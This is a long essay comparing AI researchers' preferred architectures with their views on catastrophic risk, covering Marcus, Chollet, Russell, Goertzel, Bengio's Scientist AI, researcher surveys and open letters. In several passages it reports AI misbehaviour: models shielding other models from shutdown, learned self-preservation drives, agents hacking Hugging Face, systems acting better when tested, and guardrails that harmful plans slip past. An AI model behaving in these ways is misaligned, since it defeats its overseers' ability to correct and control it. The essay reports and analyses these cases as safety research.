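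In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus describes neural networks, in their usual use, as function approximators. They learn to match examples and may fail on inputs unlike those examples. In the 1990s, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it turned the final 1 into a 0. A one-line program that copies its input can't make this mistake. Today's LLMs copy odd numbers easily, so the experiment illustrates his worry without showing how far it applies to them.

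Marcus's view of risk follows from this unreliability. *Govern or be governed* (Zuckerman, 2025) reports a talk in which Marcus said that society had organised itself around a single experimental technology. More reliable models don't necessarily solve the problem, because users may check their answers less often. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and users check nine answers in ten. Errors slip through in 0.5% of answers. If a better model gets only 1% wrong but users check just two answers in ten, errors slip through in 0.8%.

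This is why Marcus wants strict regulation of a technology he considers overrated. He replied to companies that call regulation a threat to innovation with the example of aeroplanes, which LeCun uses to argue for patience. In slides on the website of the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, Marcus imagined a good future that began with a global AI agency in 2023, and a bleak one in which the world "got stuck on LLMs" and a few companies became more powerful than states. In May 2026, Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page listed a commentary he co-wrote about the country's 1,200 AI bills and the lack of a good test for any of them.

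In the slides, the good future includes better technology, so his research bet and his policy support each other. Rules requiring reliability would also favour the kind of AI he recommends. But the argument about misplaced trust applies equally to a neurosymbolic system that makes mistakes.

Marcus's low opinion of LLMs is less useful as reassurance. Zuckerman reports him saying that China was welcome to plan an invasion of Taiwan with chatbots, because they handle novel situations so badly. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so it would be rash to count on AI being incompetent. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus also says that the big companies are quietly adding symbolic methods to their products, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. If he is right that AGI requires combining neural networks with symbolic methods, the companies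 he criticises may already be on the way to building it.

### Chollet's case against a sudden explosion

François Chollet created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a lab whose first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis.

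Program synthesis takes a lot of computing power (SiliconANGLE, 2025). With 50 instructions to choose from at each step, there are about 10<sup>17</sup> possible ten-step programs, and a computer testing a million a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. If a neural network could narrow each step to three likely instructions, only 59,049 programs would remain, and the search would take a fraction of a second.

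Chollet is best known in debates about risk for a 2017 essay against the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems that design their own successors would soon far surpass humans. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method beats chance across all possible problems. He also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a brain isolated from them can't simply become more intelligent.

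Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem averages over all possible worlds, including those without any patterns, but the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky's example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). With 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than one that always predicts a 73% chance of heads, and it loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair.

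This refutes the argument from the theorem. Yudkowsky's other example is less decisive. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch in three days, without a surrounding culture of Go players, and surpassed everything people had discovered about the game. But Go, unlike medicine and politics, has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that science improves its own tools and methods yet progresses at a steady rate, because whenever one part speeds up, another holds it back. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster will not quite double their speed. But AI may also shorten the experiments, which would raise that limit.

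*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives Chollet some support. It shows that AI capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time between generations quickly approaches zero. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. If no generation can take less than a month, the pace settles at 12 generations a year and capability stays finite. Capability would still grow about 4,000-fold a year, so this limit would do little to reassure people worried about losing control.

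Chollet discussed AGI on the podcast Lightcone in March 2026, in *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the interview, he predicted AGI by about 2030, possibly as a program of under 10,000 lines that works on a large store of knowledge. He was optimistic about people's place in that future, since those with expertise can use AI to do more. His calm seems to rest on gradual progress and his long-held view that intelligence is a tool without goals of its own, rather than on AGI being far away.

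A short program would bring its own dangers. Ten thousand lines take up about half a megabyte, so a thief could copy the program in a second. If it also needed little computing power, restricting chip supplies would no longer do much to control it. According to the same summary, Ndea favours systems that keep improving without human engineers. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might make it easier for people to lose control, and Amodei wants legal speed limits to prevent it.

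### Two sceptics who expect something else to work

Stuart Russell also thinks the industry has relied too heavily on scaling, but he still worries about the risk from AI. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from what people do. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he called this "provably beneficial" AI.

Anna's household robot starts with a 50% probability that she cares only about getting her tea quickly and a 50% probability that she also cares about keeping the toddler safe. Then it sees her carry a cup the long way round the child. Someone who cared only about speed would do that one time in ten, and someone who also cared about the child would do it nine times in ten. The robot now assigns a 90% probability to Anna caring about the child. If it is still unsure whether she would mind it shutting the toddler in the hall, it has a reason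 to ask her first.

That reason weakens as the robot grows more confident. In the earlier example, Anna's veto was worth 5 points to the robot because it prevented a 10% chance of losing 50. If the robot puts the chance at 0.1%, the veto is worth only 0.05, which might not justify even a slight delay. This is fine if the robot has understood her, but if she took the long way round to look out of the window, it has learned something false. Russell's proofs hold only if the robot has a roughly correct idea of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. Nobody has built a general-purpose AI on these principles.

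Russell describes the competition to build AGI as a race towards a cliff edge. In October 2025 he backed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. He often compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor.

Both his design and his alarm rest on his view that a capable machine with a fixed, incomplete objective is dangerous whatever its architecture. He includes the approach taught in his own textbook, so this view is more than a convenient criticism of rivals. It also means he would still worry if LLMs failed, since their replacement might pursue a bad objective more competently.

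Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, likewise doubts that LLMs alone will achieve AGI and expects another design to succeed soon. His project, OpenCog Hyperon, keeps knowledge in a shared network of linked facts and procedures. Neural networks, logical reasoning and evolving programs can all read and add to it. One part might recognise a cup, another infer that it is hot, and a third work out how to carry it. The network also contains Hyperon's own programs, so the system can inspect and rewrite them.

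Goertzel is conditionally hopeful about AGI. Replying in 2025 to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argued that a mind's values depend on its design, its experiences and the purposes people use it for. He therefore worries about a few companies or governments controlling AGI, and wants it to develop on an open network that nobody owns. His organisation SingularityNET runs such a network with its own cryptocurrency, so he gains financially if people accept this argument.

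Decentralisation would make Hyperon hard to stop if its values turned out badly, because somebody would have to shut it down on thousands of independently owned computers, and it could meanwhile rewrite itself. Russell and Goertzel agree about LLMs and both expect more capable successors, but they disagree about whether good values are likely to develop along with intelligence.

### How Scientist AI works

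Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his plan changes only the training objective and how the data is presented, so it doesn't depend on LLMs failing. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he agrees that AI still lacks fundamental pieces, but he shares Russell's fear of what comes next because companies are spending enormous sums.

He argues that ordinary training gives models goals nobody chose. Imitating human text may teach them human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding them for results may teach them to get results by any means. As evidence that they pick up human drives, he cites experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown, although they had no obvious reason to.

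*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account from Bengio's organisation LawZero, divides agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to act. The researchers want to build a very intelligent system with hardly any goals and few ways to act. Its two main parts are a generator that produces possible explanations and an estimator that estimates their probability.

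If a contractor wrote that a bridge is safe, Scientist AI's training data would record only that the contractor made this claim. The generator has to include "the bridge is safe" as a possible explanation for the claim, and it may add others, such as "the contractor wants to be paid".

In a hypothetical example, 90% of bridges of a certain type are safe. A contractor would call 95% of the safe ones safe, but also 60% of the unsafe ones, so the contractor's claim that a bridge is safe raises the probability that it is safe only from 90% to about 93%. A sensor on the bridge then gives a reading that occurs on 5% of safe bridges and 80% of unsafe ones. This reading is entered in the data as a fact and lowers the probability to 47%.

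Scientist AI would learn the difference between a fact and a claim largely from proofs, program outputs and scientific data. It would then have to apply that difference to subjects such as psychology and politics, which, like most subjects people care about, have few facts verified in these ways. Bengio and colleagues treat its ability to do this as an assumption that experiments must check. If the assumption fails, Bengio expects the system to give cautious probabilities rather than confident falsehoods. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he promises that it won't lie, though it may withhold knowledge.

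Scientist AI's first practical use would be to check other companies' agents. Suppose a water company's agent proposes an update to the software that controls the pumps. Scientist AI estimates the chance of a serious failure at 0.1% without the update and 2% with it. The update would make such a failure about 20 times as likely, so a guardrail that allows no more than a doubling would block it. Bengio says society should choose the limit.

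The check can be trusted only if the estimator has no incentive to favor a particular result, so developers must never reward predictions for their effects. They may not even choose between two saved versions by comparing how each one's predictions turned out. Rewarding a system for future accuracy would give it an incentive to make the world more predictable, which Bengio points out it could do by killing everyone.

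The proof of safety comes down to a short inequality:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If we group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training data, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. For example, if a catastrophe requires the predictor to misclassify 20 separate dangerous steps as safe, and a typical predictor makes each mistake independently 10% of the time, R is 10<sup>−20</sup>. Even if training multiplied R by a billion, the probability of catastrophe would be at most one in 100 billion.

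But the mistakes might have a common cause. A predictor that is wrong about one toxin could get all 20 steps wrong at once, and R might then be closer to 10%. The rarity of dangerous predictors is also not enough by itself, because accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks too, and training finds them by selecting for accuracy. The argument therefore depends on training not favouring dangerous predictors, even by accident. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but haven't measured R or C in a real system.

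### Objections to Scientist AI

A forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose voters trust Scientist AI so much that forecasting a 90% chance of victory for one candidate would give her a 90% chance, while forecasting 10% would give her 10%. Either forecast would be accurate, so choosing between them would mean choosing the likely winner.

Bengio proposes asking the estimator a narrower question, which has one answer: if the system published 90%, what would her chance be? Ordinary code then chooses among the forecasts that would come true, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest taking the one that commits least about the future. People can inspect this code, which is an improvement, but somebody still has to write the rule it follows. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that getting accurate answers to such "what if" questions is an open problem.

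An honest answer could be dangerous if someone acts on it. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and receiving a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers by estimating the harm of releasing them. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop the public from asking what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Both measures work only if someone keeps them in place. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is partly why LawZero has recruited a prominent board.

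A commenter on Bengio and colleagues' first paper doubted that a powerful hypothesis generator would stay unaware of itself, since it would probably form hypotheses about itself too. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this in their newer paper, where the predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers as long as training never rewards it for those effects.

The difficulty is greater for the agent that Bengio now wants to build from the predictor. It would choose actions by their predicted results, much like LeCun's planner, and would have the same weakness, because a search for good plans also finds harmful ones that the guardrail mistakenly allows. Bengio replies that one network would both choose actions and estimate harm, and that its developers would train it not to pursue plans where that estimate is uncertain. The guardrail would also assess harm as people describe it in ordinary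 language, so it might reject a plan to shut a toddler in the hall, which a rule about hot tea would allow. But the July 2026 proof doesn't cover agents, which most customers want.

The most common practical objection is that Scientist AI won't keep up with competing systems. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that it will always be behind systems that can act, because it can't run experiments. Bengio replies that it can learn from records of experiments run by people and other systems, and that an agent built on it could choose the most informative experiments, subject to the guardrail. He also expects Scientist AI to reason better than an LLM, because it has to build its arguments from statements it can check.

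Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, was sceptical because companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models more capable. Bengio said the companies are too busy competing with one another, and conceded that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, but he thinks a full-scale model would take billions. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply.

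Wiblin also asked whether safety researchers would do more good by patching current systems. If patches cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they remove four times as much risk as a perfect design that removes the last 10%. Bengio wants people to try both approaches. He admitted that everybody, "including me", likes to feel good about their work, and that this creates a bias.

He is confident that the design offers a way to prevent an accidental loss of control, so he now considers a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI the more likely danger. He therefore wants a coalition of governments to share control of the most advanced systems.

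### What "safe by construction" would have to mean

LawZero calls its work "safe-by-design", and its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) promises no trade-off between accuracy and safety. AMI Labs similarly calls its future systems controllable and safe. In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, d'Avila Garcez (2026) suggests that neurosymbolic AI could make AI safer, fairer, more reliable and less wasteful of energy. All three present the competing design as dangerous and their own as safe because of how it works.

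In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. In December 2023 VERSES, a company that develops an approach called active inference, published an open letter as an advertisement in the *New York Times*. VERSES said it had found a path to AGI, though it had not shown anyone a system close to human level, and invited OpenAI to help.

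An active-inference agent favors plans that are likely to produce the observations it prefers and give it new information. Such a robot might try a locked door on its way to the kitchen to find out what is behind it. Engineers can read its beliefs and preferences more easily than those of an LLM, which is an advantage. But it has goals, and a built-in curiosity that Scientist AI's designers deliberately left out.

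Jeff Hawkins, founder of the brain-research company Numenta, makes a simpler argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He says that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, builds a model of the world, while older parts supply fear, hunger and ambition, so a machine that copied only the neocortex would have no more desires than a map does. Bengio agrees that understanding can be separated from wanting, but thinks that keeping them apart during training takes great care. Hawkins's machine would also need a goal before it could do anything useful, and Russell's objection would then apply.

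These claims are only worth much if some result could prove them wrong. The table suggests one for each design.

| Design | Claimed source of safety | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective-driven AI (AMI Labs) | Guardrails on every plan | Outsiders find plans that pass the guardrails and still hurt someone |
| Provably beneficial AI (Russell) | Uncertainty about what people want | The machine misreads people and then ignores their corrections |
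| Hyperon (Goertzel) | Open, decentralised development | Nobody can withdraw a harmful version |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | No stake in the outcome | It deceives as often as an ordinary model trained on the same data |
| Active inference (VERSES) | Readable beliefs and preferences | Curiosity leads it past a limit that its readable beliefs gave no warning of |
| Cortex-like AI (Hawkins) | No built-in drives | With a harmless goal, it resists interruption |

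A fair test would compare systems of equal ability, since a weak system can do little harm. It would also need many trials. If a system completes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000. To support a claim of one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure, all resembling real use. Even that many would not support the claim if the model recognised tests and behaved better in them.

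LawZero's planned experiments come closest to this standard. Bengio intends to train a small model from scratch by his method and compare its honesty and ability with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. He also wants to fine-tune a larger model and track whether deception falls as training continues. His team has already had trouble measuring ability. Most of the freely available models they tried scored worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests.

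## What surveys and open letters show

Most of the people discussed so far are famous, and several lead a laboratory. Surveys reach thousands of researchers who have no company to promote, so they offer a better test of whether a technical belief goes along with a view of risk. But at least 90% of the people invited don't respond, and those who do may not resemble the rest.

### Expecting AGI and fearing it

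O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) believe their survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, is the largest of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had written AI papers in an online archive. About 5% completed the survey. The analysis covers 4,260 respondents, 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations. They answered before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so their opinions concern weaker AI than today's.

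When asked whether AGI is inevitable, with no definition of AGI supplied, 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Respondents also wrote down the one thing that most worried them about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Existential risk accounted for about 3% of answers, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Answers differed between respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable and those who disagreed.

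| Main worry | Thinks AGI inevitable | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

If a technical belief logically implied a view of risk, it would produce a gap of this kind, since people don't fear losing control of a machine they don't expect to exist. The gap is also small. Although the ratio is five to one, 95 of every 100 people who thought AGI inevitable worried most about something other than losing control. These percentages correspond to a correlation of only about 0.1 in size, where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means either perfectly predicts the other. The correlation for hype is nearer 0.2.

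Worry about existential risk is a better predictor of belief that AGI is inevitable than the reverse. Among people who took a side on AGI, roughly nine in ten of those who named existential risk thought AGI was inevitable, compared with about two-thirds of the whole group. Few people seem to make extinction their chief worry without expecting AGI, but expecting AGI seems to do very little to cause that worry.

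The difference in worry about privacy is harder to explain, because expecting AGI doesn't imply caring more about personal data. Respondents who wrote about hype mostly used up their one answer, which left little room to mention privacy, but that could lower the privacy figure only from 5% to about 4.6%. The two camps must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in where they live or what they work on, and that difference could also explain part of the gap in existential worry. O'Donovan and colleagues caution that their test doesn't establish causes.

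People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Researchers who expect a very powerful technology have more to hope for and more to fear, so belief in AGI can shift their policy preferences in either direction. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits, a view that a single scale from worried to unworried would not capture.

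The survey's main limitation for testing research bets is that people can consider AGI inevitable whatever design they expect it to have. LeCun, Amodei, Russell and Goertzel would all fall into the same group, because the survey doesn't distinguish people who expect AGI to come from LLMs from those who expect it to come from something else.

### Why 3% and 40% can both be right

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology. That may be true, but the 3% figure is weak support for it, because the question allowed only one answer and people tend to name present harms over uncertain future ones. A researcher could put the chance of human extinction at 10% and still write "misinformation" after seeing faked videos that week.

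Surveys that ask for probabilities give a very different impression. Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for such estimates in 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of their respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind that survey focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for a number treats them as having privileged access to the future. The objection is reasonable, and Hinton has similar doubts about his own number. But what worries a person most is a different question from how large a risk is, so neither survey shows that the other is mistaken.

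### Does the employer matter?

Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. This could reflect commercial interest, habits of thought picked up from colleagues, or who chooses to work in industry.

Other answers are hard to explain by commercial interest. Firms benefit from hype because it attracts investment, yet 7% of researchers in firms named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% elsewhere. Companies also gain from training models on whatever they find online. Even so, 43% of researchers in industry wanted companies to use only material whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 47% in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors on that question.

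Employees evidently don't adopt every opinion that would suit their employer. But "industry" covers many companies, and a bank's machine-learning engineer has a much smaller stake in the subject than someone with shares in Anthropic. O'Donovan and colleagues also take their results as support for the idea behind the certainty trough, that people near a technology are less sure of it than people one step removed. However, they compared researchers mainly with the general public, and the trough's most interesting prediction is about executives and investors.

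### Belief in today's methods

Field came closer to measuring a technical bet by asking whether existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers among them came through a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

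Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average ratings varied by occupation.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
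| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The people with the most faith in current methods are also the least inclined to call the risks overstated, but this is much weaker evidence of a link between the two beliefs than it appears to be.

One reason is that the averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people. Field doesn't give the number, but all nine averages are whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7 and 3.57 is 25/7, for example). The industry averages fit a group of 14 in the same way. If two of the seven safety researchers had answered 2 instead of 5 on existing paradigms, the group's average would have been 2.71, not far above the academics' 2.40.

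Averages for whole groups can also suggest a link that doesn't exist among individuals. In a hypothetical survey, all 10 safety researchers are worried, and 8 of them believe in current methods. Of 100 academics, 20 believe in current methods, and 30% of both the believers and the others are worried. Belief has no connection with worry within either group. When the groups are combined, though, 14 of the 28 believers are worried (50%), compared with 26 of the 82 others (32%). The link comes entirely from the safety researchers, who chose their job because they were worried.

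Field also examined how individuals' answers correlate and drew a network of the strongest correlations, each at least 0.25. The network links the beliefs that AIs will be tools without goals, that people can turn them off, that they will develop a drive for self-preservation, that the risks are overstated, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. It also includes how soon respondents want AGI, but not the belief about existing paradigms.

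A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in answers, so the threshold is low. Absence from the network doesn't prove that belief in current methods is unrelated to worry, and some of the links in it are nearly automatic, since hardly anyone would agree both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that its risks are overstated. Still, the pattern matches what the comparison of individuals suggested. Field calls the two camps "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Roughly the same division separates Zuckerberg from Amodei, who both build LLMs, and LeCun from Russell, who both doubt them.

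Some respondents did base their view of the risk on the technology. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI. Another answered almost the opposite, that people wrongly assume warnings about catastrophe are only about LLMs. The first respondent treats LLMs' failure to reach general AI as a reason for calm, while the second recognizes that another design might reach it.

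Field reports that 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and that this belief correlates strongly with other beliefs. But the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. A researcher who expects AGI next year and one who expects it in 2060 but wants to prepare now would both have to disagree with it.

Field attributes the disagreement to unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee-fetching robot. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

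Reading about these ideas may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about them. In a small experiment within his survey, Field gave each respondent one of four passages at random and asked the same questions before and after. Three of the passages warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This doesn't support the hope that a good explanation would settle the matter, but it doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as a cause, since a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

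### Doubting scaling without feeling safe

Doubts about scaling were common elsewhere too. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 panel report. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% would prioritize systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI.

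If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% (76 + 77 − 100) must hold both views, so at least 70% of those who doubt scaling preferred caution. This is only mild evidence of concern, because few people would favor an unacceptable balance. The percentages also don't show whether believers in scaling are more or less cautious. Of the 24% who didn't call success unlikely, anywhere from one in 24 to all of them could have chosen caution.

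The phrase "current approaches" has also become ambiguous. A respondent who took it to mean only training larger models on more text could have answered "very unlikely" in 2025 and still expected AGI to come from the reinforcement learning and better algorithms that LLM companies have since relied on.

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), shows in more detail how the beliefs combine. It polled researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced LLMs, in May and June 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. The published results cover 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey. These 327 had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and they made up about 5% of everyone who met that standard.

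Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest error in the survey, so most researchers did not share the faith in scaling that people noticed in public debate. 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Since only 17% believed in scaling, more than half of those who found a catastrophe plausible must have doubted scaling or taken no side.

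Michael and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to vary together. They named the leading group "scaling maximalism". It accounted for 11.7% of the variation between respondents, more than any other group. Respondents who scored high on it tended to think that language models understand language and that the field does not focus too much on scale.

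The possibility of catastrophe was not among that bundle's five strongest items, but it appeared in another bundle, "deep learning pessimism", which accounted for 5.2%. This second bundle was associated with the views that most research in the field is dubious science, that work on explaining models is on the wrong track, and that the field's future effect on the world won't be good. People with these views find AI dangerous partly because they think it is poorly understood and badly done. Gary Marcus makes a similar argument.

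The correlations are consistent with this. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between questions on different topics. The weakest of these is 0.28, and none involves the question about catastrophe. The correlation between faith in scaling and fear of catastrophe must therefore be 0.28 or less, accounting for at most 8% of the variation. But questions within the section on AGI and major risks correlated positively with one another, so people who thought recent progress was leading towards AGI were somewhat more likely to find a catastrophe plausible. O'Donovan and colleagues found the same tendency two years later.

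Views of private firms varied with where respondents worked. Among academics, 82% thought these firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. On whether a catastrophe was plausible, the differences that stood out were demographic, with 46% of women and 53% of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority saying it was. Michael and colleagues suggest an explanation unrelated to research bets, which is that these groups may have seen more of the harm that technology already does.

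The survey is now dated, and many respondents have probably changed their minds about scaling. The question about scaling also concerned problems in language processing, a lower bar than human-level AI. Americans made up 58% of respondents but about 35% of the members of the field's main association. These limits affect the percentages more than the finding that optimism about scaling and fear of catastrophe were largely separate.

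### What argument could not resolve

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, brought together 22 people in two camps. The concerned camp, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with outstanding records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%.

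Neither camp moved far towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between them by about one point. The camps were closer on the risk of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which included a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics put that risk at 30% and the concerned put it at 40%.

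So the sceptics also thought AI could be harmful. Much of the disagreement was over how soon the harm might come and how bad it would be, which are separate parts of a risk stance. The institute chose participants for their risk estimates rather than the designs they favoured, and 22 people can't represent a profession. But if the main source of disagreement had been a technical question about LLMs, the participants would have had a strong incentive to find it.

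### What a better survey would ask

Together, these surveys suggest that researchers who think AGI is coming are somewhat more likely to worry about catastrophe. None measures both preferred architecture and views on risk well enough to connect the two. O'Donovan and colleagues recorded respondents' worries in detail but not their preferred architectures. Field asked about existing paradigms as a whole, so a supporter of JEPA and a supporter of neurosymbolic AI would both answer "disagree."

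To connect researchers' bets on an architecture to their stances on risk, a survey would need to ask, for each of several architectures, how likely it is to reach human level by a given date and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. If supporters and critics of LLMs disagreed about whether LLMs will reach human level but agreed about the danger if they do, their bets would affect their stances only through their forecasts, as logic requires. If each group rated its own favourite as the safest, interest or habit would be a better explanation.

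If 40% of one group were worried and 30% of the other, such a survey would need about 350 respondents from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a response rate of 5%, that means inviting 7,000 people per group. Plenty of people work on LLMs, but it would be hard to find 7,000 who build joint embedding predictive architectures.

### Who signs open letters

Surveys don't identify famous scientists and executives, but open letters provide a public record of which ones agreed with a letter enough to sign it. This record is hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish people who refused to sign from people who never saw the letter, and because the organisers decide whom to approach.

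Counts of signers can also mislead if the sizes of the groups they come from are left out. Suppose that 90 of 9,000 LLM researchers and 10 of 500 neurosymbolic researchers sign a warning. The neurosymbolic researchers signed at twice the rate, 2% compared with 1%, although the counts alone make the LLM researchers look far more alarmed.

The best-known letter is a single sentence from May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted to show how many experts took those risks seriously. A letter with that purpose naturally attracts signatures from people who are worried.

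The statement's signers had made, or would later make, quite different research bets. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, whose companies build LLMs, along with Hinton, Bengio and Russell. It also names Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. Sutton has a very similar technical background to Barto's, but he expects AI to succeed humanity and is not alarmed by the prospect.

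LeCun did not sign, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Neither did his employer, Meta, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks*. LeCun's absence fits his bet against LLMs, but Meta's can't be explained that way, because the company was building LLMs like the other labs.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, organised the more demanding call to prohibit superintelligence. The ban would end only with scientific agreement on safety and strong public support, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, as The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported, but the leaders of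 the American labs did not.

The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted signatures from staff at eight developers. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which American developers said they were trying to build. The count found six signatories at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them from the companies' leadership. It found nobody at Meta, where LeCun still worked, or at xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The only company leader it found was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese LLM developer z.AI.

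The table adds the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, using the names on its website at the launch.

| | Research bet | 2023, extinction | 2025, superintelligence | 2026, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | None obvious | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Bengio | Predictor without goals | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Russell | Machines unsure what people want | Signed | Signed | Absent |
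| Hassabis | LLMs and world models | Signed | Absent | Absent |
| Altman | LLMs | Signed | Absent | Absent |
| Amodei | LLMs | Signed | Absent | Absent |
| LeCun | World models | Absent | Absent | Absent |

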